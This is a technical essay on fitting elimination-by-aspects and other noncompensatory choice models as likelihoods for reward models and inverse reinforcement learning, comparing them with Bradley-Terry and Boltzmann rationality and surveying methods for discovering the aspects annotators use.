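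Response times might help, but only if we add an assumption about what takes the time, because Tversky's model doesn't cover speed. Suppose each aspect comes to mind at random, at a rate proportional to its weight. In a choice between A and B, the unshared aspects weigh 23, so one of them soon comes up. Between B and C they weigh only 3, so the annotator would take nearly eight times as long on average, even though that choice is less evenly split. If annotators instead gather evidence until one answer is clearly ahead, the more lopsided choice should be quicker. The experiment with tilted bars showed this pattern, with people taking longest over ties. For long answers, the developer would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

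Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of which aspects an annotator used. An annotator who picks B over A by elimination should say "it explains the steps" about nine times for every two mentions of the diagram, and should never cite something that both answers have. Someone who weighs strengths and weaknesses is more likely to say that B is too long but worth it. Reasons can mislead, because people often can't tell what influenced them, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. So the developer should check each reason with a further choice. If an annotator says they rejected an answer for its length, the developer can improve everything except its length and see whether the annotator still rejects it.

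## How would an elimination likelihood be fitted in reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning?

Marketing researchers have fitted elimination by aspects to people's choices, but searches of the machine-learning literature found no reward model or inverse reinforcement learner whose likelihood is elimination by aspects or a preference tree, though they may have missed one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses a tree to represent the reward function rather than the choice likelihood, and notes that methods of its kind typically assume Boltzmann-rational labels.

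The pairwise likelihood below is therefore a proposal. Its parts are well known, but no one has tested them together on data from real annotators.

### A likelihood for pairs

A reward model normally takes an answer and outputs one score. It could instead output K numbers between 0 and 1, one for each aspect in a list that we assume, for now, is given. The number z_k(x) is the degree to which answer x has aspect k, so an answer that explains most of its steps might get 0.9 for "explains its steps". Each aspect also has a positive weight w_k, which is the same for every answer. The network learns the degrees and weights together from the annotators' choices.

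Restle's formula needs the weight of what i has and j lacks. With degrees, this becomes

N(i, j) = Σ w_k × max(0, z_k(i) − z_k(j))

and the likelihood is

p(i over j) = N(i, j) / (N(i, j) + N(j, i))

If every degree is 0 or 1, this is exactly Restle's formula. Fractional degrees also fit the original model if we replace each aspect with many smaller aspects, each a cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The cutoffs are evenly spaced and share the weight w_k equally. An answer with a degree of 0.9 passes nine tenths of the cutoffs and an answer with 0.6 passes six tenths, so the cutoffs that separate them have a total weight of 0.3 w_k.

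The total weight of an answer is now W(i) = Σ w_k z_k(i). For any number a, max(0, a) − max(0, −a) is just a, so

N(i, j) − N(j, i) = Σ w_k (z_k(i) − z_k(j)) = W(i) − W(j)

The probability of choosing i is therefore 1/2 plus (W(i) − W(j)) / 2D, as before, where D = N(i, j) + N(j, i).

W is therefore the natural score to use in the next stage, when the developer trains the chatbot. That stage needs one number per answer, and in any pair, annotators choose the answer with the higher W more than half the time. In the example with three chatbot answers, a network that matched the pairwise probabilities would put A first, whereas Bradley-Terry put B first. W also can't exceed the sum of the weights, so the chatbot can't raise its score indefinitely by exaggerating one quality. But the scale of W is arbitrary, because doubling all the weights leaves every probability unchanged. Developers usually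 subtract a penalty when the chatbot departs from its original behaviour, and they would have to choose the scale of W and the size of that penalty together.

Suppose "clear" has weight 10 and "short" has weight 5. The first answer has degrees of 0.8 for "clear" and 0.3 for "short", and the second has 0.6 and 0.5. The first answer's weighted advantage on "clear" is 2 and the second's on "short" is 1, so the annotator picks the first answer 2/3 of the time. The answers' total weights are 9.5 and 8.5, which differ by 1, the same as the difference between the two advantages.

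One could also replace max(0, z_k(i) − z_k(j)) with z_k(i) × (1 − z_k(j)), treating each degree as the probability that the aspect is present. The numerators still differ by W(i) − W(j), and the formula has no kinks, which helps training. But the example then gives 0.57 instead of 0.67, because two answers that are equally clear to a degree of 0.8 now count as partly different in clarity. An answer that is at least as good in every respect is also no longer certain to win, so the version with max stays closer to elimination.

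Economists have reached the same ratio by another route. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that people find a comparison hard when it involves large trade-offs. The ease of comparing two options rises with the difference in their value divided by a distance, and for goods with several attributes that distance adds up the differences attribute by attribute. One of their examples uses phone plans:

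| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | $3.45 |
| 2 | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| 3 | $32.00 | $1.60 |

A person who uses about 11.35 gigabytes a month would save $11.30 by switching from plan 2 to either of the others. If each dollar counts as one unit of weight, the likelihood above has them pick plan 1 over plan 2 more than 99% of the time, since plan 1's only drawback is a fee that is five cents higher. They pick plan 3 over plan 2 only 61% of the time, because plan 3 saves them $32 on data but has a fee that is $21 higher. Bradley-Terry, with total cost as the reward, gives the same probability for both choices.

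Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on large sets of pairwise choices. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the most complex trade-offs than on the simplest. For goods with several attributes, the model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices. These results are good evidence that the ratio matters but weak evidence for elimination, because people in Shubatt and Yang's theory weigh everything, though imprecisely.

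### Dominated choices

If i has at least as much of every aspect as j, and more of one, N(j, i) is zero, so the likelihood needs a lapse rate like the one Görür and colleagues used. With probability ε, the annotator picks at random:

P(i over j) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) p(i over j)

If ε is 1%, an annotator picks a dominated answer once in 200 comparisons, and each such label adds log 200, or about 5.3, to the training loss instead of infinity. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) learned rewards from people's choices between short video clips. It adjusted the Bradley-Terry model in a similar way, on the grounds that raters have a constant chance of error however large the difference in reward.

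Bradley-Terry has the opposite difficulty with dominated options. If annotators always pick the Paris trip with a cash bonus over the same trip without it, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so these labels put no limit on the gap. Elimination fits the same labels with a bonus of any size.

### Parameters and gradients

The extra outputs add very few parameters compared with the billions in the underlying language model. If the network's last layer holds 4,096 numbers, a Bradley-Terry model needs 4,097 parameters to turn them into a score, while a model with 64 aspects needs about 262,000, including the aspect weights.

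The training loss also looks familiar. Leaving out lapses, the log odds of choosing i over j are

log N(i, j) − log N(j, i)

so a developer can keep the logistic loss of Bradley-Terry and put this quantity in place of r(i) − r(j). The difference is that N(i, j) depends on both answers, so the program has to compare their aspects before it can compute the loss.

The same label changes the two models by different amounts. Under Bradley-Terry, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the winner's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model's probabilities already match the annotator's, this gradient is 0.48 for the label "A over B" and 0.33 for "B over C". Under elimination, the gradient with respect to the weight of the winner's advantages is (1 − p) / N, where N is the total weight of those advantages. This is 0.48/12, or 0.04, for A over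 B and 0.33/2, or 0.17, for B over C. The elimination gradient is therefore about four times as large for B over C as for A over B, because B and C are similar and a small change in weight has a large effect on the choice between them.

This sensitivity can also make predictions worse. Suppose the Paris trip has a weight of 100 and the cash bonus a weight of 1, and the network gives the trip without the bonus a degree of 1 for "Paris" but the trip with the bonus only 0.99. This small error gives the trip without the bonus an advantage of 1 unit, which exactly cancels the bonus, so the predicted probability of choosing the trip with the bonus falls from 1 to 1/2. The same error would hardly matter in a comparison with Rome. The network therefore has to be most accurate about the aspects that two answers share, which should have no effect on the choice. Pushing the degrees towards 0 and 1 as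 training goes on would reduce the problem but make the gradients less smooth.

Two identical answers cause trouble as well, since the formula gives 0/0. Kohli and Jedidi's two-stage model suggests a fix. Give each answer an aspect of its own with weight exp(r(x)), where r(x) is one more output of the network, and add this to the answer's side of the formula:

p(i over j) = (N(i, j) + exp(r(i))) / (N(i, j) + N(j, i) + exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

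Choices between identical answers now split evenly. If all the shared weights are zero, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so the developer can start from an ordinary reward model and test whether shared aspects improve its predictions. The total weight then includes exp(r(x)) and no longer has an upper limit.

The weights are hard to interpret on their own. Halving every answer's degree for an aspect and doubling the aspect's weight changes none of the probabilities, because only the product w_k z_k enters the formula. A large w_k may mean only that the network's degrees for that aspect span a narrow range. To make the weights interpretable, the developer has to fix the range of degrees, for instance by choosing one answer that has none of the aspect and another that has it fully.

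### Choices from larger sets

When the annotator picks from more than two answers, Tversky's recursion gives the exact probability of each choice. It requires the choice probabilities for every smaller set that the annotator might reach by eliminating answers. With nine answers, the recursion involves at most 511 sets, including the full one, which a computer can handle easily, but with twenty it can involve over a million.

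Kohli and Jedidi's theorem about fixed orders offers a way round this, because it turns each choice into a single random ordering of the aspects. A program can simulate the annotator as follows:

1. Add an extreme value shock to the logarithm of each aspect's weight.
2. Sort the aspects from the highest sum to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, discarding the options that lack each aspect, and skip any aspect that all or none of the remaining options have.
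4. Record the option that is left.

The share of runs in which an option wins estimates its probability of being chosen. If that probability is 1/3, a thousand runs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The computation per run grows with the number of options and aspects, not with the number of subsets.

This simple simulation is awkward for training. If an option has a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it never wins in a thousand runs, and its estimated log-likelihood is then minus infinity. The simulation also gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the sorted order, and therefore the winner, unchanged.

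A better method uses the fact that the observed winner must have had every aspect that eliminated anything. The program draws only from the winner's aspects, so no run returns zero, and at each round it multiplies its estimate by the winner's share of the useful weight. For answer B in the menu of three, B's aspects weigh 11 out of 24, so every run starts with 11/24. With probability 2/11 the program draws the diagram, which leaves only B, and the run ends at 11/24. With probability 9/11 it draws "explains its steps", which leaves B and C, and the run ends at 11/24 × 2/3. The average over many runs is 1/3, the exact probability.

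The same runs also give the gradient. Each run consists of a few draws, whose log probability in the original model is a smooth function of the weights. The program differentiates this log probability and averages the result over the runs, counting each run in proportion to its final product.

A preference tree needs no simulation, since its probabilities are simple products. Kohli and Jedidi advise starting with a small tree, then adding levels, and only then adding aspects that cut across branches, with a statistical test at each step. They cite Bentley and Seetharaman (2016), who fitted an unrestricted model, with an aspect for every group of options, to a household panel's choices among only five brands. A chatbot developer can't build a tree of particular answers this way, because each prompt brings new answers. The branches would have to be properties that any answer could have, such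 as "contains code" and, further along that branch, "the code runs".

### Demonstrations as choices among trajectories

For demonstrations, the options in an elimination model can be all the trajectories the person could have followed, as in Boltzmann rationality. The aspects are then properties of a whole trajectory, such as passing to the left of an obstacle or taking less than ten minutes.

Suppose ten nearly identical routes pass to the left of an obstacle and one passes to the right, and all eleven have the same reward. Boltzmann rationality gives the left side a probability of 10/11. Elimination gives each side a probability of 1/2 if "left" and "right" are aspects of equal weight and the aspects that distinguish the left routes from one another have almost no weight.

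The difference affects what the learner infers. If people go right half the time, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the right route is better by log 10, or about 2.3. If the designer's software had produced a hundred left routes instead of ten, the inferred advantage would be 4.6, so the apparent preference comes from how the software samples routes.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, ran an experiment much like this one. People chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicts that the left path's share will fall to 23%, but 41% of this group chose it. With 37 people, the group was large enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but too small to distinguish 41% from 47.5%. Elimination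 gives 41% if about 15% of each right-hand path's weight is unique to that path, and 47.5% if none of it is.

### One draw per plan or one per step

For behaviour that unfolds over time, we also have to decide how often the person draws a new aspect. Suppose a walk has five junctions, each with a scenic turning and a fast one, and "scenic" and "fast" have equal weight. A person who draws one aspect for the whole walk is equally likely to take all five scenic turnings or all five fast ones. A person who draws again at each junction usually mixes the two, and takes all five scenic turnings on only one walk in 32, on average.

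A learner that is wrong about how often the walker draws an aspect will misjudge the strength of the evidence. Suppose it sees one fully scenic walk with five junctions and compares two hypotheses: that the aspects have equal weight, and that "scenic" weighs nine times as much as "fast". With one draw per walk, the second hypothesis makes the walk 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as probable. If the walker drew only once but the learner assumes a draw at each junction, it counts one decision as five and gets a ratio of (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19.

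Drawing aspects at every step resembles the usual Boltzmann formula for single actions, which also adds fresh randomness each time. For most journeys, one draw per plan seems more plausible, because people who want a scenic walk normally still want one at the next corner, though they may change their minds on a long walk.

With one order of aspects per plan, the likelihood of a trajectory ξ is a mixture over orders:

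P(ξ | w) = Σ P(π | w) × P(ξ | π)

Here π is an order of the aspects, and the sum runs over all orders. The probability of an order is the product of the probabilities of its successive draws. Each draw's probability is the weight of the aspect drawn divided by the total weight of the aspects remaining just before that draw. In the strict model, P(ξ | π) is 1 if ξ is the last trajectory left and 0 otherwise.

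Elimination alone is poorly suited to real movements, because thousands of trajectories may pass every test and differ by only a few millimetres. A sensible version uses aspects to screen trajectories and then applies Boltzmann rationality to those that remain. For example, a person might rule out every path that carries coffee over a laptop, and then choose a reasonably short one from the rest. If chance affects where an action leads, the options should be policies instead of trajectories, and an aspect might be "has less than a 5% chance of arriving late".

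The likelihood of several demonstrations from one person depends on whether the person draws a new order of aspects for each one. If so, we compute the mixture over orders for each demonstration and multiply the results. If the person always keeps the same order, we multiply the demonstrations' probabilities within each order, then take the weighted sum over orders. For five separate walks, all scenic, with equal weights on the orders, the first calculation gives 1/32 and the second gives 1/2.

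Ten aspects can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but many of these orders lead to the same eliminations, and the program needs only the draws that eliminated an option. It can sample those draws as it does for chatbot answers. Finding the surviving trajectories is harder because nobody can list them all. A motion planner can search for a good trajectory subject to constraints, but the designer would also have to approximate the likelihood's sum over all the survivors, as Boltzmann learners already do for the full set of trajectories.

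Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a likelihood with a similar hidden layer. They model people as choosing among single actions and ready-made routines, such as driving to a familiar landmark. The learner sees the actions but not the routines, so its likelihood sums the probabilities of every sequence of routines that could have produced the observed path. In one simulation, a taxi driver planned with routines that the learner didn't know in advance. After five trips, the learner that allowed for routines gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while an ordinary Boltzmann learner gave it less than 0.03. In another test, the learner that allowed for routines knew them in advance. As it saw more trips, it kept giving the true reward a high probability, while the Boltzmann learner gave it less and less.

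The gain on human data was smaller. In the game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan's learner predicted from the first few clicks which of two articles a player was heading for. Routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%, still below that of a method with hand-made features. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially, which Cundy and Filan regard as a serious obstacle to practical use. A mixture over aspect orders would face a similar obstacle.

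### Cheaper repairs to Boltzmann rationality

Elimination needs aspects, weights and often simulation. Several smaller changes to the Boltzmann formula address some of the same errors.

The simplest approach is to let β vary between comparisons. In principle this can reproduce pairwise elimination exactly, as it did for the three chatbot answers with total weight as the reward. But if β can take any value for any pair, almost any rewards can fit almost any data, so something other than the choices has to set β. Under elimination, the weight of the unshared aspects sets it. Varying β doesn't help with the eleven routes or with Debreu's records, because the rewards are equal.

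Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge bias and set β accordingly. They tested this method on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. A chatbot trained with the variable β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with under 2% with a fixed β and 42.4% before this training. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for types where its judgements were near chance.

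These are large effects, but the method solves a different problem. It reduces the influence of labels that a judge rates as unreliable, whereas the annotator who prefers A to B and B to C has made no mistake. It also isn't strictly a likelihood, because β depends on which answer won. Suppose the first answer is better by one point, and β is 0.9 if the annotator chooses it and 0.1 if they choose the other. The two choices then have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.48, which add up to more than 1. Horter and colleagues describe the change as reweighting observations.

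*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) comes closer to elimination. It gives each feature its own β in each comparison, and a β of zero means that the person ignored that feature. If we drew one distinguishing aspect with probability proportional to its weight, gave it a very large β and set the rest to zero, we would have Restle's formula. But in the paper, before asking a question, the robot decides which features the person will attend to, whereas an elimination likelihood averages over the possibilities.

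Bobu and colleagues kept a single reward but adjusted the choice probabilities for similar options. Their model, LESS, divides exp(r) for each trajectory by the number of trajectories like it, counting near matches as fractions. Each of the ten left routes then has about a tenth of the right route's weight, so each side has a probability of about 1/2. The idea comes from Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, in which a person draws an attribute and then picks among the options that have it. LESS takes much less computation than elimination and handles duplicate routes just as well.

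LESS still requires the designer to choose the features that define similarity. Its bandwidth, which determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar, comes from the spread of the sampled trajectories and not from anyone's choices. So LESS can't learn that one person cares which side of the obstacle they pass and another doesn't, whereas an elimination likelihood can learn this given the right menus.

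The correction also disappears when the set contains only two options. Each resembles the other to the same degree, so both get the same divisor and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. LESS would therefore still rank B above A when trained on the annotator's pairwise choices.

Its results with a robot arm were mixed. Twelve people showed the robot how to carry a mug of coffee in three tasks, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues ran each inference ten times, with a different sample of alternative trajectories each time, and measured how consistent the answers were. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than Boltzmann when the samples contained 10 to 100 trajectories, and the two were about equal with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues explain that Boltzmann learns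 most from demonstrations that have few similar alternatives, and a pool of twelve is likely to include some. They acknowledge that nobody knew the true reward in these tasks, so these comparisons measured consistency, not accuracy. In simulations, where they did know the true reward, each model did better on data it had generated.

The nearest existing method to elimination gives up the single reward. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn several reward functions in order of priority. A doctor might compare two treatments on effectiveness and look at side effects only if the effectiveness is about the same. For the first reward function, the probability that x is significantly better than y is

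1 / (1 + exp(−α (r₁(x) − r₁(y) − t)))

where t is the smallest difference that matters and α measures how consistently the person applies it. With α at 5 and t at 1, a lead of 2 settles the choice 99% of the time and a lead of 0.2 settles it in x's favour only 2% of the time. If neither option is significantly better, the next reward function decides in the same way. All of this is differentiable, so Hüyük and colleagues can train it by gradient descent, and the learner discovers the reward functions and their order from the preferences alone.

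This shows that noncompensatory reward learning is practical to set up. The model differs from elimination by aspects because its order of priorities is the same on every occasion and its randomness comes from errors in applying that order. Its thresholds also apply to differences between two options, so majority choices can form a cycle, which never happens under elimination by aspects. Suppose treatments X, Y and Z have effectiveness of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and each has much harsher side effects than the one before. If the threshold t is 1 and errors are rare, X beats Y and Y beats Z on side effects, but Z beats X on effectiveness.

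### Deciding whether the extra work pays

A developer can compare these likelihoods by how well they predict choices left out of training. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two models on 1,812 human preferences between pairs of trajectory segments. The usual model assumes that people prefer the segment with more total reward. The regret model assumes that they prefer the segment that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, which the usual model reduced to 0.62 and the regret model to 0.57.

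Some test data distinguish elimination from Bradley-Terry much better than others. If annotators compare only two answers to each prompt, Bradley-Terry can fit any single prompt perfectly, so elimination can do better only if aspects carry over between prompts. Even with all three pairs of chatbot answers, the best Bradley-Terry scores lose only about 0.007 bits per comparison. The same scores lose about 0.064 bits per choice when they predict choices from all three answers at once, so each of those choices provides about nine times as much evidence.

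Kohli and Jedidi give similar advice for elimination models in general. A data set that always offers the same menu may show no violation of IIA even if people violate it constantly, and a plain logit model will then fit just as well. They recommend repeating pairs of options across menus while changing the other options. A chatbot developer could do this by showing A and B alone to some annotators, and together with C or a close copy of A to others.

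## How can the aspects be found when nobody has listed them?

An elimination likelihood needs a list of aspects, which so far a designer has supplied. Annotators don't provide one, so the learner has to infer from the answers they picked which features they were looking for.

Without a tree to restrict the model, the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of options, n. There is one weight for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 groups of options that an aspect could separate from the rest. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so we can fix their total, which leaves 2ⁿ − 3 free weights.

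With nine options, there are 509 free weights but only 36 pairs to compare. Larger menus would help, because the 502 possible menus of two or more options have 1,793 independent choice probabilities between them. But no annotator will choose from every menu many times.

Even three options have five free weights but only three pairs. The table shows the original set of weights for the three chatbot answers and an alternative set.

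| Answers that have the aspect | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 12 | 24 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 6 |
| B and C | 9 | 22 |

Both sets make the odds 12:11 for A over B, 12:10 for A over C, and 2:1 for B over C. B beats C in the original set because of its diagram, which no other answer has, but in the alternative set because of something that A has too. When all three answers are available, C's probability is 0.17 under the original set and 0.19 under the alternative. A developer would need about 1,200 choices from all three answers to distinguish these probabilities by two standard errors.

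### A prior over lists of aspects

Görür and colleagues infer the list of aspects from the choices. They represent it as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each aspect, where an entry is 1 if the option has the aspect and 0 if it doesn't. The choices alone can't determine the matrix, so the method needs a prior that allows any number of aspects but favours fewer.

They used the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani, in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, explain with a story about a restaurant that serves infinitely many dishes. The customers enter one at a time:

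1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. The i-th customer takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, where m is the number who took it.
3. The i-th customer then tries some new dishes, α/i of them on average.

The customers stand for options and the dishes for aspects. If α is 3, then on average each option has three aspects, and nine options have about 8.5 different aspects between them. Some aspects belong to many options, while others belong to only one or two. The customers' order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of the resulting pattern, so the designer can list the options in any order.

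Görür and colleagues gave α and each weight a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1. They computed the likelihood from the number of times each option won each comparison, using Restle's formula with a lapse rate of 0.01.

Bayes' rule then gives every combination of matrix and weights a probability, but there are far too many combinations to list. The program explores them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a random matrix and keeps making small random changes, chosen so that in the long run it visits each combination about as often as that combination's probability warrants. One round has four steps:

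1. For each option, reconsider every aspect that at least one other option has. The prior probability that the option has it is m/N, where m of the other options have it and N is the number of options. The program weighs this against how well the choices fit with and without the aspect, then draws a 0 or a 1.
2. For each option, redraw the aspects that belong to it alone. The program considers up to five of these at a time and compares all 32 combinations.
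3. For each weight, propose a new value near the old one, and accept it with a probability that depends on how well it fits the choices and the prior.
4. Redraw α.

Suppose an option is one of nine, and six of the other eight have some aspect. The prior odds that this option has it too are 6:3. If the observed choices are five times as probable without it, the odds fall to 2:5, and the program gives the option that aspect with probability 2/7.

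The program sometimes got stuck, so Görür and colleagues gave each option one permanent aspect of its own. With only these aspects, the model would be a Bradley-Terry model. Their weights can shrink towards zero if the choices don't support them. The limit of five in step 2 is an approximation. Görür (2007), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Discrete Latent Variable Models for Unsupervised Learning*, replaced it with a sampler that needs no limit and reported the same scores on the tests that follow.

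### Two trips and nine celebrities

The first test used Tversky's trips to Paris and Rome, each with and without a small bonus. Görür and colleagues simulated 100 choices for each of the six pairs. From these choices alone, the program found that the two Paris trips share an aspect that the Rome trips lack, and that the Rome trips share one too.

The simulation used one bonus aspect, shared by both of the better trips, but the program inferred two separate aspects with similar weights, one for each city. No number of pairwise choices could have corrected this. When both trips include the bonus, a shared bonus doesn't affect the choice and two separate ones balance, so the choice is even either way. The simulated choices also came from elimination by aspects, so this test checks the program but not whether people choose that way.

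The second test used real choices. In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather spend an hour talking to. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, and the experimenters expected people to treat members of the same profession as similar. Görür and colleagues fitted each model to the choices for 35 of the 36 pairs and predicted the choices for the remaining pair, leaving out each pair in turn. The table gives the average negative log likelihood of the predictions, where lower is better.

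| Model | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 17.57 |
| Bradley-Terry | 4.66 |
| Elimination, 12 learned aspects | 4.50 |
| Elimination, 15 learned aspects | 4.31 |
| Elimination, hand-built tree | 3.95 |
| Elimination, any number of learned aspects | 3.92 |
| The observed frequencies themselves | 2.89 |

The last row is the best possible fit, because no prediction can fit the choices better than their own frequencies. The hand-built tree has an aspect for each profession and one for each person. The program wasn't told the professions, yet it predicted as well as the tree. The difference between 3.92 and 3.95 is too small to mean much.

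Bradley-Terry also did quite well, achieving 88% of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for the learned aspects. It fitted worse than the learned aspects on 26 of the 36 pairs, and Görür and colleagues note that it missed a few of them completely. The choices are pooled across people, so disagreement about whether athletes are more interesting than politicians could also explain the pattern.

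The tree has 12 aspects, but the learned model used between 30 and 50, and Görür and colleagues couldn't recognize the tree's structure in them. The models with 12 and 15 learned aspects could have represented the tree exactly, but they predicted choices less well than the tree did. So the method can predict choices well without finding the simple explanation the experimenters had in mind, though we don't know that their explanation was the true one.

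### Good predictions from the wrong aspects

Görür and colleagues wanted the choice probabilities, not the true aspects, so they don't regard this as a fault. Averaging over many different matrices can still give good predictions, because matrices that fit the observed pairs often give similar probabilities for the missing pair.

Reward learning usually requires more than that. The two sets of weights for the chatbot answers agree on every pair, but they differ on how the developer should improve C: by adding a diagram like B's under the original weights, or by copying something from A under the alternative. Testing on held-out pairs can't show which set is right if both make the same predictions.

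Görür suggests multiplying the weight of the shared aspects by a number s between 0 and 1 and adding the result to both sides of the comparison. The model is then elimination by aspects when s is 0 and Bradley-Terry when s is 1. If s were 0.1, the weight of 9 that B and C share would add 0.9 to each side, and the annotator would pick B over C 60% of the time instead of 67%. Görür thinks this might help recover the aspects when nobody has compared some of the pairs, but doesn't test it.

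Prior knowledge of how the options are related can also help. Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012), in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, changed the Indian buffet process so that related options tend to share aspects. The designer supplies a family tree of the options. Each aspect starts out absent at the root and may switch on along any branch, with a higher chance on longer branches, and every option beyond that point then has it. In the tree they used for the celebrity example, if an aspect has a 50% chance of belonging to any given person and one politician has it, another politician has a 93% chance of having it, while an athlete's chance remains 50%. Unlike a preference tree, this prior allows aspects that cut across the branches, but makes them unlikely.

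Miller and colleagues simulated choices among nine options from 15 sets of aspects that followed such a tree. With five choices per pair, the tree prior came close to recovering the true aspects, while the ordinary buffet prior used many more aspects and still predicted less well. The buffet prior's predictions reflected the options' three groups only after more than 100 choices per pair. By 1,000 choices per pair, the two priors predicted equally well. A tree with the right groups but weaker ties within them gave results in between, so the designer's tree doesn't have to be perfect. But all of these choices were simulated, and the designer still has to know roughly which options are alike.

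A more basic problem makes both methods unsuitable for chatbots. Each entry in the matrix is a separate unknown, which the program can infer only from choices that involve the option it describes. If a tenth celebrity joined the list, the ordinary buffet prior would assign each known aspect to the newcomer with probability m/10, where m is the number of the first nine who have it. The probabilities would be the same for a boxer as for a poet, and so would the predicted total weight. A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, and this method would give all of them the same expected score.

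### Aspects that a program can read from the text

To score new answers, the developer has to define each aspect as a function of an answer's content, so that a program can check the text for it. This also reduces the counting problem, although the developer still has to find the right aspects. With 32 aspects there are only 31 free weights, however many answers the annotators compare, and comparisons from every prompt help to estimate them.

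The simplest approach is to list the aspects in advance and pay people to rate answers on each one. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model partly on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The model has one output for each quality and another for overall preference. This method doesn't find any new aspects, and Zhang and colleagues point out that good ratings of this kind are scarce.

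In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose the list instead. For each comparison, the model reads the two texts and the annotator's choice, then suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then goes back through the comparisons and judges which text should be chosen under each principle, or whether the principle is irrelevant. The program scores each principle by the number of annotators' choices it predicts correctly minus the number it predicts incorrectly, and keeps those with the highest scores. Findeis and colleagues call these principles a constitution.

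By default, the program also discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it could remove the aspects that matter most for elimination. For example, an annotator might reject every answer that contains a threat, but the program would drop that principle if few comparisons included such an answer.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for aspects without asking a language model to guess at reasons. They subtract one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using 32 features, with only about four active for any one pair. Up to this point, the method doesn't use the annotators' choices.

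A language model then reads five pairs that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model uses it to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues drop the feature if these labels don't correlate significantly with its activity.

The method gave varied results across seven data sets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), answers that refuse the request win 31 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length, and answers with headings, lists and bold type win 19 points more often. Reddit users like jokes and informality, while annotators in two of the other data sets dislike them. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in each of six data sets. That number is encouragingly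 small compared with the 30 to 50 aspects for nine celebrities.

The method can only find features that differ between the two answers. Elimination by aspects has the same limit, since aspects that both options share don't affect the choice. The aspects developers can discover therefore depend on how they generate the answers. If both answers in every pair were secular, no one could learn from the data whether annotators want secular answers. Movva and colleagues compare two data sets whose annotators had the same instructions. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, which differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in topic.

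The embeddings also limit which aspects the method can find. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. If an annotator discards wrong answers first, correctness is one of the aspects behind the choice, and this method would probably miss it.

### Adding up the aspects or eliminating by them

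None of these methods combines its aspects by elimination. Zhang and colleagues average the scores, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression, so their model is Bradley-Terry with a weighted sum of features as the difference in reward. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out features inside a language model and passes them to a reward head that produces one score. Findeis and colleagues have a language model choose using the whole constitution, without specifying what happens when two principles conflict.

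A weighted sum can rank answers differently from elimination even when both use the same aspects. Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. One answer gets 4 on four of them and 0 for correctness, and another gets 3 on everything. The averages are 3.2 and 3.0, so the incorrect answer ranks higher. Now suppose the annotator chooses by elimination, and an answer has one aspect for each quality on which it scores at least 2. The second answer has all five aspects and the first lacks the one for correctness, so the annotator always picks the second. Scoring several qualities does make it harder for a chatbot to get a high reward by improving one and neglecting the rest, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but an average still lets four high scores make up for a very low one.

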